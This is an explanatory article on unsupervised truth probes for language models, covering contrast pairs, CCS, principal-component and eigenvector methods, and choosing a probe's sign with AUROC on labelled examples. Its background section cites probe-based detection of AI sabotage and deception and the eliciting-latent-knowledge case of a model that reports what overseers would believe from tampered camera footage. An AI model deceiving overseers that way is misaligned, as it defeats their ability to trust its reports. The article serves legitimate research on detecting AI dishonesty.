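# Choosing the sign of an unsupervised truth probe with a small labelled validation set

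## Truth probes, contrast pairs and AUROC

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether a piece of text is true. Researchers usually train one on statements labelled true or false. To train an unsupervised truth probe, they instead use logical relations between statements, chiefly that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question, to look for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. This training does not determine which end of the direction corresponds to true. Researchers commonly settle this by scoring a few labelled examples and reversing the probe if the true ones do not tend to score higher. They normally check this with AUROC, a statistic that measures how well a score ranks one class of examples above another.

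### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at the last token can depend on everything before it, so it is a natural place to look for information about a whole sentence.

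A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into a single score:

$$s = w^\top h + b$$

Here $w$, the weight vector, has one number for each entry of $h$, and $b$, the bias, is a single number that some probes leave out. Fitting a probe changes only $w$ and $b$, while the language model stays frozen. The line through the origin in the direction of $w$ is the probe's axis, and an activation's score depends on how far along this axis it lies. The axis does not determine which end means "true", so this is a further choice, called the probe's orientation or sign.

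Fitting a probe to labelled data determines both its axis and its sign. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception by language models, trains linear probes on transcripts with a label $y$, which is $+1$ for falsehoods and $-1$ for the rest. Training minimises the average of $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, which is small when the score $s$ and the label have the same sign. A high score on such a probe means "false" because the researchers labelled falsehoods $+1$.

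### Eliciting latent knowledge

Labels help only where people can supply correct ones. This problem motivated *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). A model that learns to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and a model that learns to produce text people rate highly may produce errors the raters cannot detect. A probe fitted to the same people's labels can be wrong in the same cases.

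Even labels with no mistakes may not be enough to single out an honest model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report what it "knows" when people cannot check the answer. In their example, an AI guards a diamond, and people judge its plans by the camera footage each plan would lead to. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still looked fine. A model that predicts the doctored footage correctly must somehow represent the tampering, so the developers train it to answer questions, using easy cases where people are sure what happened. Two different reporters could answer all of these cases correctly. One translates the model's picture of events into human terms, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. They disagree only when the footage fools people,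 which is when the answer matters. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved formally that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

That theorem concerns strategies that depend only on what a system does, so it does not rule out methods that examine activations. A probe trained without human labels cannot have learned to copy the labellers. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, make the more modest claim that unsupervised probing does not require assuming that the model's truth-values agree with human ones. Such a probe might still pick up a representation of what people believe, if the model has one, since human beliefs also tend to give a statement and its negation opposite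 values.

### Contrast pairs and mean normalisation

Burns and colleagues needed something to replace the labels, and they used contrast pairs. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with each answer:

- $x^+$: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- $x^-$: "Are cats mammals? No"

One of these texts is true and the other false, and the researcher can know this without knowing which is which. The method works for any task with two mutually exclusive answers. For example, a film review can be followed by "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The researcher runs the language model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

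These two activations differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The first difference is the same in every pair and probably much the larger, so a method that looked for whatever separates the two activations would most likely find a detector for the word "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues computed the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts, $\mu^+$, and the mean of all the "No" texts, $\mu^-$, and subtracted each from its own group:

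$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

(They also rescaled the activations, but found that this mattered less.)

A simplified model makes it clear why there have to be two means. Suppose the activation for question $i$ is a plain sum of three parts: a part $q_i$ that both texts share, a part for the final word ($a_{\text{Yes}}$ or $a_{\text{No}}$), and a truth part, $+t$ for a true text and $-t$ for a false one. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the right answer is "Yes" and $-1$ if it is "No". Subtracting a single overall mean would leave a difference within each pair of $a_{\text{Yes}} - a_{\text{No}} + 2y_i t$, with the word still in it. Subtracting the two group means leaves

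$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = 2(y_i - \bar y)\,t$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the $y_i$. The word has gone. If "Yes" and "No" are right equally often, $\bar y$ is zero and every difference is either $+2t$ or $-2t$.

The same formula predicts a failure when every question in the training set has the same right answer. If that answer is always "Yes", for example, then $\bar y = 1$ and every difference is zero, because the subtraction removes truth along with the word. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both extremes with Llama 3.1 8B on proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. When every training solution was correct, unsupervised probes did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as with a balanced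 set, or better, which surprised the researchers. So real activations do not exactly follow the sum above, though balance is still the safer assumption. Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets, which itself requires labels.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, is the main method Burns and colleagues proposed. It fits a linear probe whose score passes through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

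$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

We write $\theta$ for the weight vector. $p(x)$ is meant to be the probability that the text $x$ is true, and the loss function has two terms intended to make it behave that way.

The consistency term uses the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2$$

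On its own this term has a useless solution, since a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 satisfies it perfectly. Hence the confidence term, which penalises the smaller of the two probabilities:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

This one, too, is useless alone, because a probe that called every text false would bring it to zero. The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all contrast pairs. A few values show how they work together:

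| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues minimised this loss by gradient descent from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, so they also chose among the runs without using labels.

After training, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer to a question is "Yes", namely $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$. They need not agree exactly, and the prediction is their average:

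$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]$$

For the pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 this comes to 0.85. If high values do mean "true", the answer is "Yes".

The confidence term does more than keep the probe away from 0.5. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one term at a time, using five datasets on which full CCS reached between 87% and 100% accuracy. (Their confidence term was a symmetric variant, which is small whenever at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero or one.) With the confidence term alone, average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With the consistency term alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%, and it stayed low even when they blocked the 0.5 solution by other means. Their explanation is that a probe can only be confident if its scores are far from zero, so minimising the confidence term turns the weight vector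 towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with hardly any variation, every score is close to zero, so every pair is trivially consistent.

Neither term in the CCS loss refers to truth, so any feature that reliably differs between the two members of a pair can satisfy both. On a set of political statements from a fact-checking website, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched the statements' accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy.

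### The top principal component

If high variance does so much of the work, it is reasonable to look for it directly. Burns and colleagues did this too, with a method they called Contrastive Representation Clustering. The version that uses the top principal component, CRC-TPC, involves no gradient descent at all. It starts from the difference within each normalised pair,

$$c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$$

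and takes as its weight vector the unit-length direction along which these differences vary most:

$$w^* = \underset{\lVert w \rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\; w^\top \mathrm{Cov}(c)\, w$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(c)$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, and the solution $w^*$ is its leading eigenvector. Each question gets the score $w^{*\top} c_i$. Questions that score above zero go into one group and those below zero into the other.

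Suppose there are four questions, each activation has two entries, and the differences are $(4, 1)$, $(4, -1)$, $(-4, 1)$ and $(-4, -1)$. The variance is 16 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the top principal component lies along the first coordinate. The first two questions therefore score 4 and the last two score −4.

It is not obvious why the direction of greatest variance should have anything to do with truth. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, gave a partial answer from a textbook identity. Write $s^+$ for the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and $s^-$ for the score of the "No" text. Then

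$$\mathrm{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \mathrm{Var}(s^+) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s^+, s^-) + \mathrm{Var}(s^-)$$

CRC-TPC maximises the left-hand side, which is large when both scores vary widely and one tends to be high where the other is low. The first condition resembles the confidence term of CCS and the second is a loose form of consistency, so the two methods are more similar than they look.

How closely CRC-TPC matches CCS can depend on which token the activations come from. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the answer word, CRC-TPC came within a percentage point of the typical CCS run on the same five datasets. At the full stop after the answer, CCS reached 98% on a set of statements about cities, while CRC-TPC got 51%, no better than guessing. Presumably something other than truth varied more at that token.

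Burns and colleagues compared both methods with calibrated zero-shot, a baseline that prompts the model to choose between two answers. It compares the probabilities the model gives the two answers and shifts the cut-off until each answer comes out half the time. The comparison covered six language models and ten datasets, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

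| Method | Uses truth labels to fit | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | No | 67.2% |
| CRC-TPC | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same activations | Yes | 83.7% |

This was a proof of concept on models that are now old. The four-point lead of CCS over zero-shot was uneven, with well over half of it coming from a single model, T5. On RoBERTa, CCS did slightly worse than the baseline. All the CCS figures depend on test labels for the sign, since Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two labellings gave the higher accuracy. The result drew attention because a probe fitted without labels could compete with the model's own answers.

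### AUROC

Accuracy depends on a cut-off, such as counting scores above zero, or probabilities above 0.5, as "true". An unsupervised probe may rank the examples well even when its zero point is poorly placed. AUROC measures only the ranking, so the choice of cut-off doesn't affect it.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of true examples that score above a cut-off against the share of false examples that do, as the cut-off is lowered from the highest score to the lowest. For a truth probe, the area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores above a randomly chosen false one. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their setting, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen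 diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

To compute it, compare every true example with every false example. Count 1 if the true one scores higher, ½ if they tie and 0 if it scores lower, then take the average. Say a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements the scores 0.9 and −0.3. That makes six comparisons:

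| | False: 0.9 | False: −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True: 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| True: 0.9 | ½ | 1 |
| True: 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 4.5, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means that every true example outranks every false one, and a probe that scores at random gets 0.5 on average. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one gives 2,958 comparisons, and their average score, the AUROC, was 0.893.

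This calculation doesn't use a cut-off. Adding 10 to all five scores in the small example leaves every comparison unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.75. Accuracy with a cut-off at zero would drop from 80% to 60%, because the probe would classify everything as true. The bias $b$ of a linear probe therefore has no effect on its AUROC.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the balance between the classes, because each comparison takes one example from each class. Replacing each false statement in the example with ten copies gives 60 comparisons with a total of 45, so the AUROC is still 0.75. Accuracy is much more sensitive to the balance. On those 23 statements, the probe would be right 57% of the time with a cut-off at zero, while a useless classifier that labelled every statement false would be right 87% of the time.

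With contrast pairs, a probe often gives each question a single score, as CCS and CRC-TPC do when they make predictions. The "true" examples are then the questions whose right answer is "Yes", and the "false" examples are those whose right answer is "No".

Computing an AUROC therefore requires labels, which the training did not use. CCS and CRC-TPC each produce a weight vector that divides the questions into two groups. The probe may correctly put "Are cats mammals?" in one group and "Is 22+59=237?" in the other. But the reversed weight vector would have met the training objective equally well, or nearly as well, and the result doesn't show which group has the answer "Yes", so a probe that separates the questions perfectly can still get every answer wrong if its sign is wrong.

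## Why the training objective cannot tell true from false

### Reversing a CCS probe

To reverse a CCS probe, negate both its weight vector and its bias. Every score then changes sign, and since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, every probability $p$ becomes $1 - p$. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities of the two texts in a pair. The prediction, which was $\tilde p = \tfrac12[\,p^+ + (1 - p^-)\,]$, becomes

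$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - p^+) + p^-\big] = 1 - \tilde p$$

so the reversed probe gives the opposite answer to every question. Yet its consistency term is the same as before:

$$\big[(1-p^+) - p^-\big]^2 = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2$$

The confidence term is nearly the same, but not quite. Before the reversal it is $\min(p^+, p^-)^2$, and afterwards it is

$$\min(1-p^+,\, 1-p^-)^2 = \big(1 - \max(p^+, p^-)\big)^2$$

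These are equal only if the smaller probability is one minus the larger, which means that the pair sums to one. The pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 sums to 1.1, so its loss changes:

| Probe | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum | Prediction $\tilde p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

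The reversed probe has the lower loss on this pair, which might look like evidence that the answer is "No". It isn't. The gap between the two confidence terms factorises as

$$\min(p^+, p^-)^2 - \big(1 - \max(p^+, p^-)\big)^2 = (p^+ + p^- - 1)\,\big(1 - |p^+ - p^-|\big)$$

which here is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The last factor is never negative, so reversing the probe lowers the loss when the pair sums to more than one and raises it when the pair sums to less. And the whole expression stays the same if $p^+$ and $p^-$ trade places. A probe that gave "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 would also have a lower loss after reversal, by the same 0.03, although its answer was the opposite one to begin with. The gap therefore carries no information about which member of the pair is true.

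On its own, the confidence term penalises a probe for calling both texts true but not for calling both false, so it generally pulls probabilities down. Burns and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, illustrate the downward pull with a probe that must give every text the same probability $k$. The loss is then $(2k-1)^2 + k^2$, which is smallest at $k = 0.4$ instead of 0.5.

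There is no reason to expect this pull, added up over a whole dataset, to favour the correct orientation, because the bias can offset it whichever way the weight vector points. Suppose the two normalised activations in each pair are exact opposites along the probe's axis, so that their scores are $u_i + b$ and $-u_i + b$. If we negate the weight vector but keep the bias, the scores become $-u_i + b$ and $u_i + b$, so $p^+$ and $p^-$ swap in every pair. Both terms of the loss treat the two members alike, so the total loss is the same, but every answer has reversed. Real pairs are not exact opposites, so the two losses will differ a little. The difference comes from whatever the two texts share along the axis, perhaps their topic or length, and nothing connects that to which of them is true.

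### The symmetric confidence term

Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want a downward pull, and removed it by taking the minimum over four numbers instead of two:

$$L^{\text{sym}}_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p^+,\; p^-,\; 1-p^+,\; 1-p^-\,\}^2$$

Replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ only reorders the list, so the term stays the same. For the pair above, it is 0.01 in both orientations. A probe that gives every text the same probability now does equally well at 0.4 and 0.6. Schouten and Bloem used the same term in their experiments.

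In this version, a probe and its negation have exactly the same loss, so the sign of a trained probe depends on where training started. Farquhar and colleagues began each run with a bias of zero and random weights drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, so any starting vector was as likely as its negative. Negating the starting weights negates the weights at every later step, so training ends at the negated probe. Each sign therefore has a probability of one half, however well the probe separates true from false.

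The paper also proves that for any division of the questions into two groups, even by whether a question has an odd number of letters, some probe has the lowest possible loss and predicts exactly that division. This is because the loss is an average over pairs, so replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ for only some of the questions leaves it unchanged. The paper acknowledges that such a probe may not be linear and that training may not find it. A linear probe is too constrained to produce most of these divisions, but it can always reverse all its answers at once by changing sign.

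### Eigenvectors have no preferred sign

For CRC-TPC the tie is exact from the start. The method maximises the variance of the within-pair differences along $w$, and

$$(-w)^\top \mathrm{Cov}(c)\,(-w) = w^\top \mathrm{Cov}(c)\, w$$

because the two minus signs cancel. The vector $-w$ also has length one, so it is an equally good solution. In the earlier example with four questions, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ give the same two groups, with the scores 4 and −4 exchanged.

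The sign is also arbitrary whenever researchers use principal components to find a concept in a model's activations. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes using this method to find directions that represent whether a program is correct. Each layer has its own principal component with an arbitrary sign, so the researcher has to determine the sign separately at every layer.

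Software still has to return one of the two vectors. Programs commonly compute principal components with the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into products of paired vectors, and negating both vectors in a pair leaves their product unchanged. *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007) reports that two standard MATLAB routines, given the same small matrix, returned opposite signs for the first three pairs. According to the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, the sign can depend on the algorithm and the random state. One common convention, which the Python library HyperSpy implements, is to make the entry with the largest absolute value positive. This makes the output repeatable, but the position of that entry has nothing to do with truth. Bro and colleagues proposed pointing the vector the way most of the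 data point, but noted that the result can become arbitrary when the data are centred, as the differences within contrast pairs are after mean normalisation.

### CCS as an eigenproblem

Random starting points determine the sign in CCS. Schouten and Bloem built a version without them because the accuracy of CCS varied a great deal between starts on some datasets, not to remove the ambiguity in sign. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 runs on activations at the answer word.

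Because consistency means little where all the scores are close to zero, they measured how consistent a pair is relative to the size of its scores. Let $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ be the scores of the two normalised activations in pair $i$ along a unit-length direction $n$. Perfect consistency means that they add up to zero, so one can take the squared sums and subtract the squared scores themselves:

$$\sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2 - \sum_i \big[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\big] = 2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$$

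The best direction makes this quantity as negative as possible, which happens when the scores within each pair are large and have opposite signs. Schouten and Bloem call the method Difference-Relative Contrast. It is closely related to CRC-TPC but keeps only the covariance from that method's objective and drops the two variances. A second version, Ratio-Relative Contrast, divides the squared sums by the squared scores instead of subtracting the squared scores.

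Both solutions are eigenvectors, which a computer can calculate directly. Where CCS was reliable, the new methods matched it almost exactly. On the statements about cities, with activations from the full stop, both scored 99%, compared with 51% for CRC-TPC. On SNLI, with activations from the answer word, the difference version scored 82% and the ratio version 73%, both within the range of the CCS runs.

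The sign of $n$ is still arbitrary, because negating $n$ changes the sign of both scores in a pair, which leaves each product $s_i^+ s_i^-$ and the ratio unchanged. A program may return the same vector every time, but only because of how it does the arithmetic.

COPA, one of Schouten and Bloem's datasets, consists of questions about causes and effects, such as what probably happened after a host served dinner to his guests. The leading direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones. For example, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The negated direction, which reverses the signs of these scores, would have solved the eigenproblem just as well. Schouten and Bloem learned what the axis represented, and which end was unpleasant, by reading the examples with the most extreme scores.

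The number of choices grows with the number of axes. Another experiment used four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. It found three axes in Llama-2: one for whether the statement is true, one for whether it would be true without the negation, and one for whether it contains a negation. Each axis can be reversed independently, so there are eight equally good sets of signs.

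### A supervised term that loses the sign

Even an objective that includes labels can leave the sign open. EleutherAI's successor to CCS, called VINC-S, adds two things to CRC-TPC. One is paraphrase invariance, which means that different wordings of the same statement should get similar scores. The other is an optional supervised term for cases where the researcher has some trusted labels. Let $\bar x_T$ be the mean activation of the statements labelled true and $\bar x_F$ the mean of those labelled false. The supervised term is the variance between these two means along $w$. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference (dividing by the number of points), so

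$$w^\top \mathrm{Cov}\big([\,\bar x_T \;\; \bar x_F\,]\big)\, w = \tfrac14\big[\,w^\top(\bar x_T - \bar x_F)\,\big]^2$$

and squaring removes the sign. If the true statements score 3 on average and the false ones 1, the term is $\tfrac14 \times 2^2 = 1$. Negate $w$ and the averages become −3 and −1. True statements now score lower, but the term is still 1.

The complete objective is a weighted sum of four expressions of this kind, so EleutherAI could write it as

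$$w^\top\big[\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\big]\,w$$

where the matrices represent variance, paraphrase invariance, negation consistency and supervision, and the Greek letters are weights. This is quadratic in $w$, and the best $w$ is again an eigenvector. That makes the method quick to compute, and it also means that $w$ and $-w$ tie for any choice of weights. EleutherAI therefore had to use labels again after fitting, to choose the sign by AUROC.

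Labels fix a probe's sign only if the objective depends on which class scores higher. The supervised term in VINC-S depends only on how far apart the classes are, so it does not fix the sign. The same labels can fix the sign in other methods. The difference of class means, $\bar x_T - \bar x_F$, which many researchers use as a probe, points from false to true, and swapping the labels reverses it. The logistic loss used in ordinary supervised probing, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, also depends on the sign. For an example with label $+1$ and a score of 2, the loss is about 0.13, and negating the score raises it to about 2.13.

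### Exchanging true and false

All these ties arise because swapping true and false throughout a set of statements preserves the relations between them. Suppose the statements and their negations are labelled correctly, and then every label is swapped, so that "Cats are mammals" becomes false and "Cats are not mammals" becomes true. The labels are now wrong, but every statement still has the opposite label to its negation, and every paraphrase still has the same label as the original. An objective built only from these relations must therefore give both labellings the same value. More contrast pairs, a better optimiser or a larger language model will not break the tie. The original CCS loss can distinguish the two labellings only through pairs whose probabilities do not sum to one, and so only to the extent that the probe is inconsistent.

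In CCS without a bias, the consistency term is zero when the two activations in each pair lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary through the origin, at equal distances from it. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary and can point in either of two opposite directions. The data determine where the boundary goes, but not which side corresponds to true statements.

Other logical relations do distinguish true from false. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" gives a false statement, and this rule would no longer hold if the two values were exchanged. Burns and colleagues suggested that this could identify the true group without labels.

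Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in clustering, which they call label switching. A mixture model treats data as coming from several groups, and it fits equally well however one numbers them. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) describes a case especially close to CCS, in which a regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome that researchers observe only with errors. Swapping the two hidden classes negates the intercept and the slope, just as reversing a CCS probe negates its bias and weights, and the likelihood stays the same. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) points out that a group's number becomes meaningful once the group has a substantive definition, such as "the group with the largest variance". For a truth probe, the definition could be "the group that contains 'Are cats mammals?'", provided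 that someone already knows the answer to that question.

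## How labelled examples and AUROC fix the sign

One question with a known answer is enough to choose a sign, but the probe may be wrong about that question. A probe that ranks most questions correctly could still give "Are cats mammals?" a low score, and anyone who relied on that question alone would then reverse a good probe. A set of labelled examples makes this mistake less likely.

### The procedure

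1. Fit the probe without labels, using CCS, CRC-TPC or a similar method.
2. Freeze the weight vector $w$ and the bias $b$.
3. Score a labelled validation set that contains both true and false examples.
4. Compute the AUROC of these scores.
5. If it is below 0.5, replace $w$ with $-w$ and $b$ with $-b$. Otherwise, leave the probe as it is.
6. Measure the probe's performance on separate test examples, keeping the sign from step 5.

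Freezing the probe limits what the labels can do. They choose between two opposite probes on the same axis, and they cannot move the axis. The test AUROC in step 6 can still come out below 0.5, and that is then the result to report. (Choosing the sign on the test labels would hide this kind of failure.)

The scores in step 3 should be the same kind that the probe will give in use. With contrast pairs, a researcher can score each text separately or take the difference between the two texts' scores. EleutherAI evaluated VINC-S on these differences, averaged over paraphrases, and found that taking the difference was often necessary for good performance.

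The same probe can have a much lower AUROC on pooled texts than on the differences within pairs. Suppose a probe scores the true text above the false one in all of 100 pairs, but scores some topics much higher than others. Pooling the 200 texts and comparing every true text with every false one gives 10,000 comparisons. The 100 comparisons within pairs are all correct. Any two pairs add two more, the true text of each against the false text of the other, and at least one of these must be correct. There are 4,950 ways to choose two pairs, so only 5,050 correct comparisons are guaranteed, and the pooled AUROC could be as low as 0.505. The differences, "Yes" score minus "No" score, would be positive for every question whose answer is "Yes" and negative for all the others, which gives an AUROC of 1.

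### Negating the scores gives one minus the AUROC

Let the $m$ true examples have scores $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and the $n$ false ones $f_1, \dots, f_n$. Write $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The AUROC is then

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[t_i > f_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[t_i = f_j]\Big)$$

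Negating all the scores reverses every inequality, because $-t_i > -f_j$ means the same as $t_i < f_j$, and it leaves the ties as they were:

$$A(-s) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[t_i < f_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[t_i = f_j]\Big)$$

Now add the two. Each comparison contributes $\mathbb{1}[t_i > f_j] + \mathbb{1}[t_i < f_j] + \mathbb{1}[t_i = f_j]$, and exactly one of these three conditions holds, so it contributes 1. The average is therefore 1 as well:

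$$A(s) + A(-s) = 1$$

The rule in step 5 needs the half credit for ties. Suppose two true statements score 1 and 0, and two false ones also score 1 and 0. If ties counted for nothing, the original and reversed probes would both have an AUROC of 1/4, and the rule would reverse the sign both times. With half credit, both have an AUROC of 1/2.

Negating a probe whose AUROC is below 0.5 therefore always brings it above 0.5 on the same examples. This makes "negate if the AUROC is below 0.5" and "choose the sign with the higher AUROC" the same rule, except when the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Both signs then have the same AUROC, so the researcher needs more labels or an arbitrary default.

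As an example, suppose that a probe gives four true statements the scores −2.0, −1.2, −0.4 and 0.3, and four false statements the scores −0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5. That makes 16 comparisons:

| True statement's score | False statements it outranks | Wins out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | none | 0 |
| −1.2 | none | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.9, 0.1 | 2 |

The AUROC is 3/16, or about 0.19, so step 5 reverses the probe. The true statements now score 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the false ones score 0.9, −0.1, −0.8 and −1.5, and the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. The original probe separated the two classes just as well, but it tended to score false statements higher. Before the reversal, a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would have looked better, although it separates the classes less well.

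### Accuracy as the criterion

Accuracy can also determine the sign. Scores above zero count as "true", and the probe needs reversing if fewer than half of its answers are correct. If no score is exactly zero, reversing the probe changes every answer, so the accuracy also becomes one minus its original value. In the example above, the probe gets two of the eight statements right before the reversal and six after it.

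However, accuracy depends on where zero lies relative to the scores. Suppose that two true statements score 1 and 2, and five false ones score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5. The true statement scores higher in nine of the ten true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.9 and the sign is right. But every score is positive, so the probe classifies everything as true and its accuracy is 2/7. The accuracy rule would reverse the probe, lowering its AUROC to 0.1. Accuracy would rise to 5/7, but only because the reversed probe classifies everything as false and most of the statements are false.

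This mistake happens because all the scores lie on the same side of zero and the classes are unequal in size. Mean normalisation makes the average difference within a pair zero on the training examples, but the average may be different on a validation set with other topics or another share of true statements. Choosing the sign by AUROC avoids the mistake but does not correct the cut-off. The probe in this example still needs a cut-off between 0.8 and 1, which would classify six of the seven statements correctly.

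### Platt scaling

Platt scaling turns scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic regression with the score as its only input:

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(a s + c)$$

Platt scaling chooses the slope $a$ and intercept $c$ that minimise cross-entropy on the labelled examples, which is the average negative log probability of the correct label. If $a$ is negative, higher scores on the original probe meant "false", and multiplying by $a$ reverses them. The result is a new linear probe with weight vector $aw$ and bias $ab + c$, so Platt scaling sets the sign and the cut-off together.

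The sign of the slope depends only on the average score of each class. When $a = 0$, every example gets the same probability, and the best choice is $\pi$, the share of true examples in the set. From that point, the cross-entropy $L$ changes with the slope at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=0} = \pi(1-\pi)\,(\bar f - \bar t)$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar f$ are the mean scores of the true and the false examples. If the true examples have the higher mean, this rate is negative, so a small positive slope lowers the loss. Cross-entropy is convex in $a$ and $c$, so it has no separate minimum on the other side of zero, and the best slope is positive too. If the false examples have the higher mean, the best slope is negative.

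EleutherAI published a more general theorem that covers nearly all the loss functions people use for classification. Roughly, a linear predictor can beat a constant guess only if its weight vector has a positive inner product with the difference of class means, $\bar x_T - \bar x_F$. This inner product equals $\bar t - \bar f$. Conversely, for any weight vector where it is positive, some slope and intercept will beat the constant guess.

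AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores, so a single extreme score can make the two criteria disagree. Suppose four true statements score 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and −8.0, and four false ones score −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Three of the true statements outrank every false one, so the AUROC is 12/16 = 0.75. But the true statements average −1.1 and the false ones average 0, so Platt scaling reverses the probe. With the intercept at zero, a positive slope increases the loss on the statement at −8.0 by more than it reduces the loss on the other three true statements. The cross-entropy is 0.731 with a slope of 0.1, 0.693 with a slope of zero, and 0.676 with a slope of −0.1.

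The three criteria give these verdicts on the three examples:

| Scores | Accuracy at zero | AUROC | Mean true minus mean false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: −2.0, −1.2, −0.4, 0.3. False: −0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 1.5 | 2/8, reverse | 3/16, reverse | −1.2, reverse |
| True: 1, 2. False: 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.5 | 2/7, reverse | 9/10, keep | 0.68, keep |
| True: 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, −8.0. False: −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 5/8, keep | 12/16, keep | −1.1, reverse |

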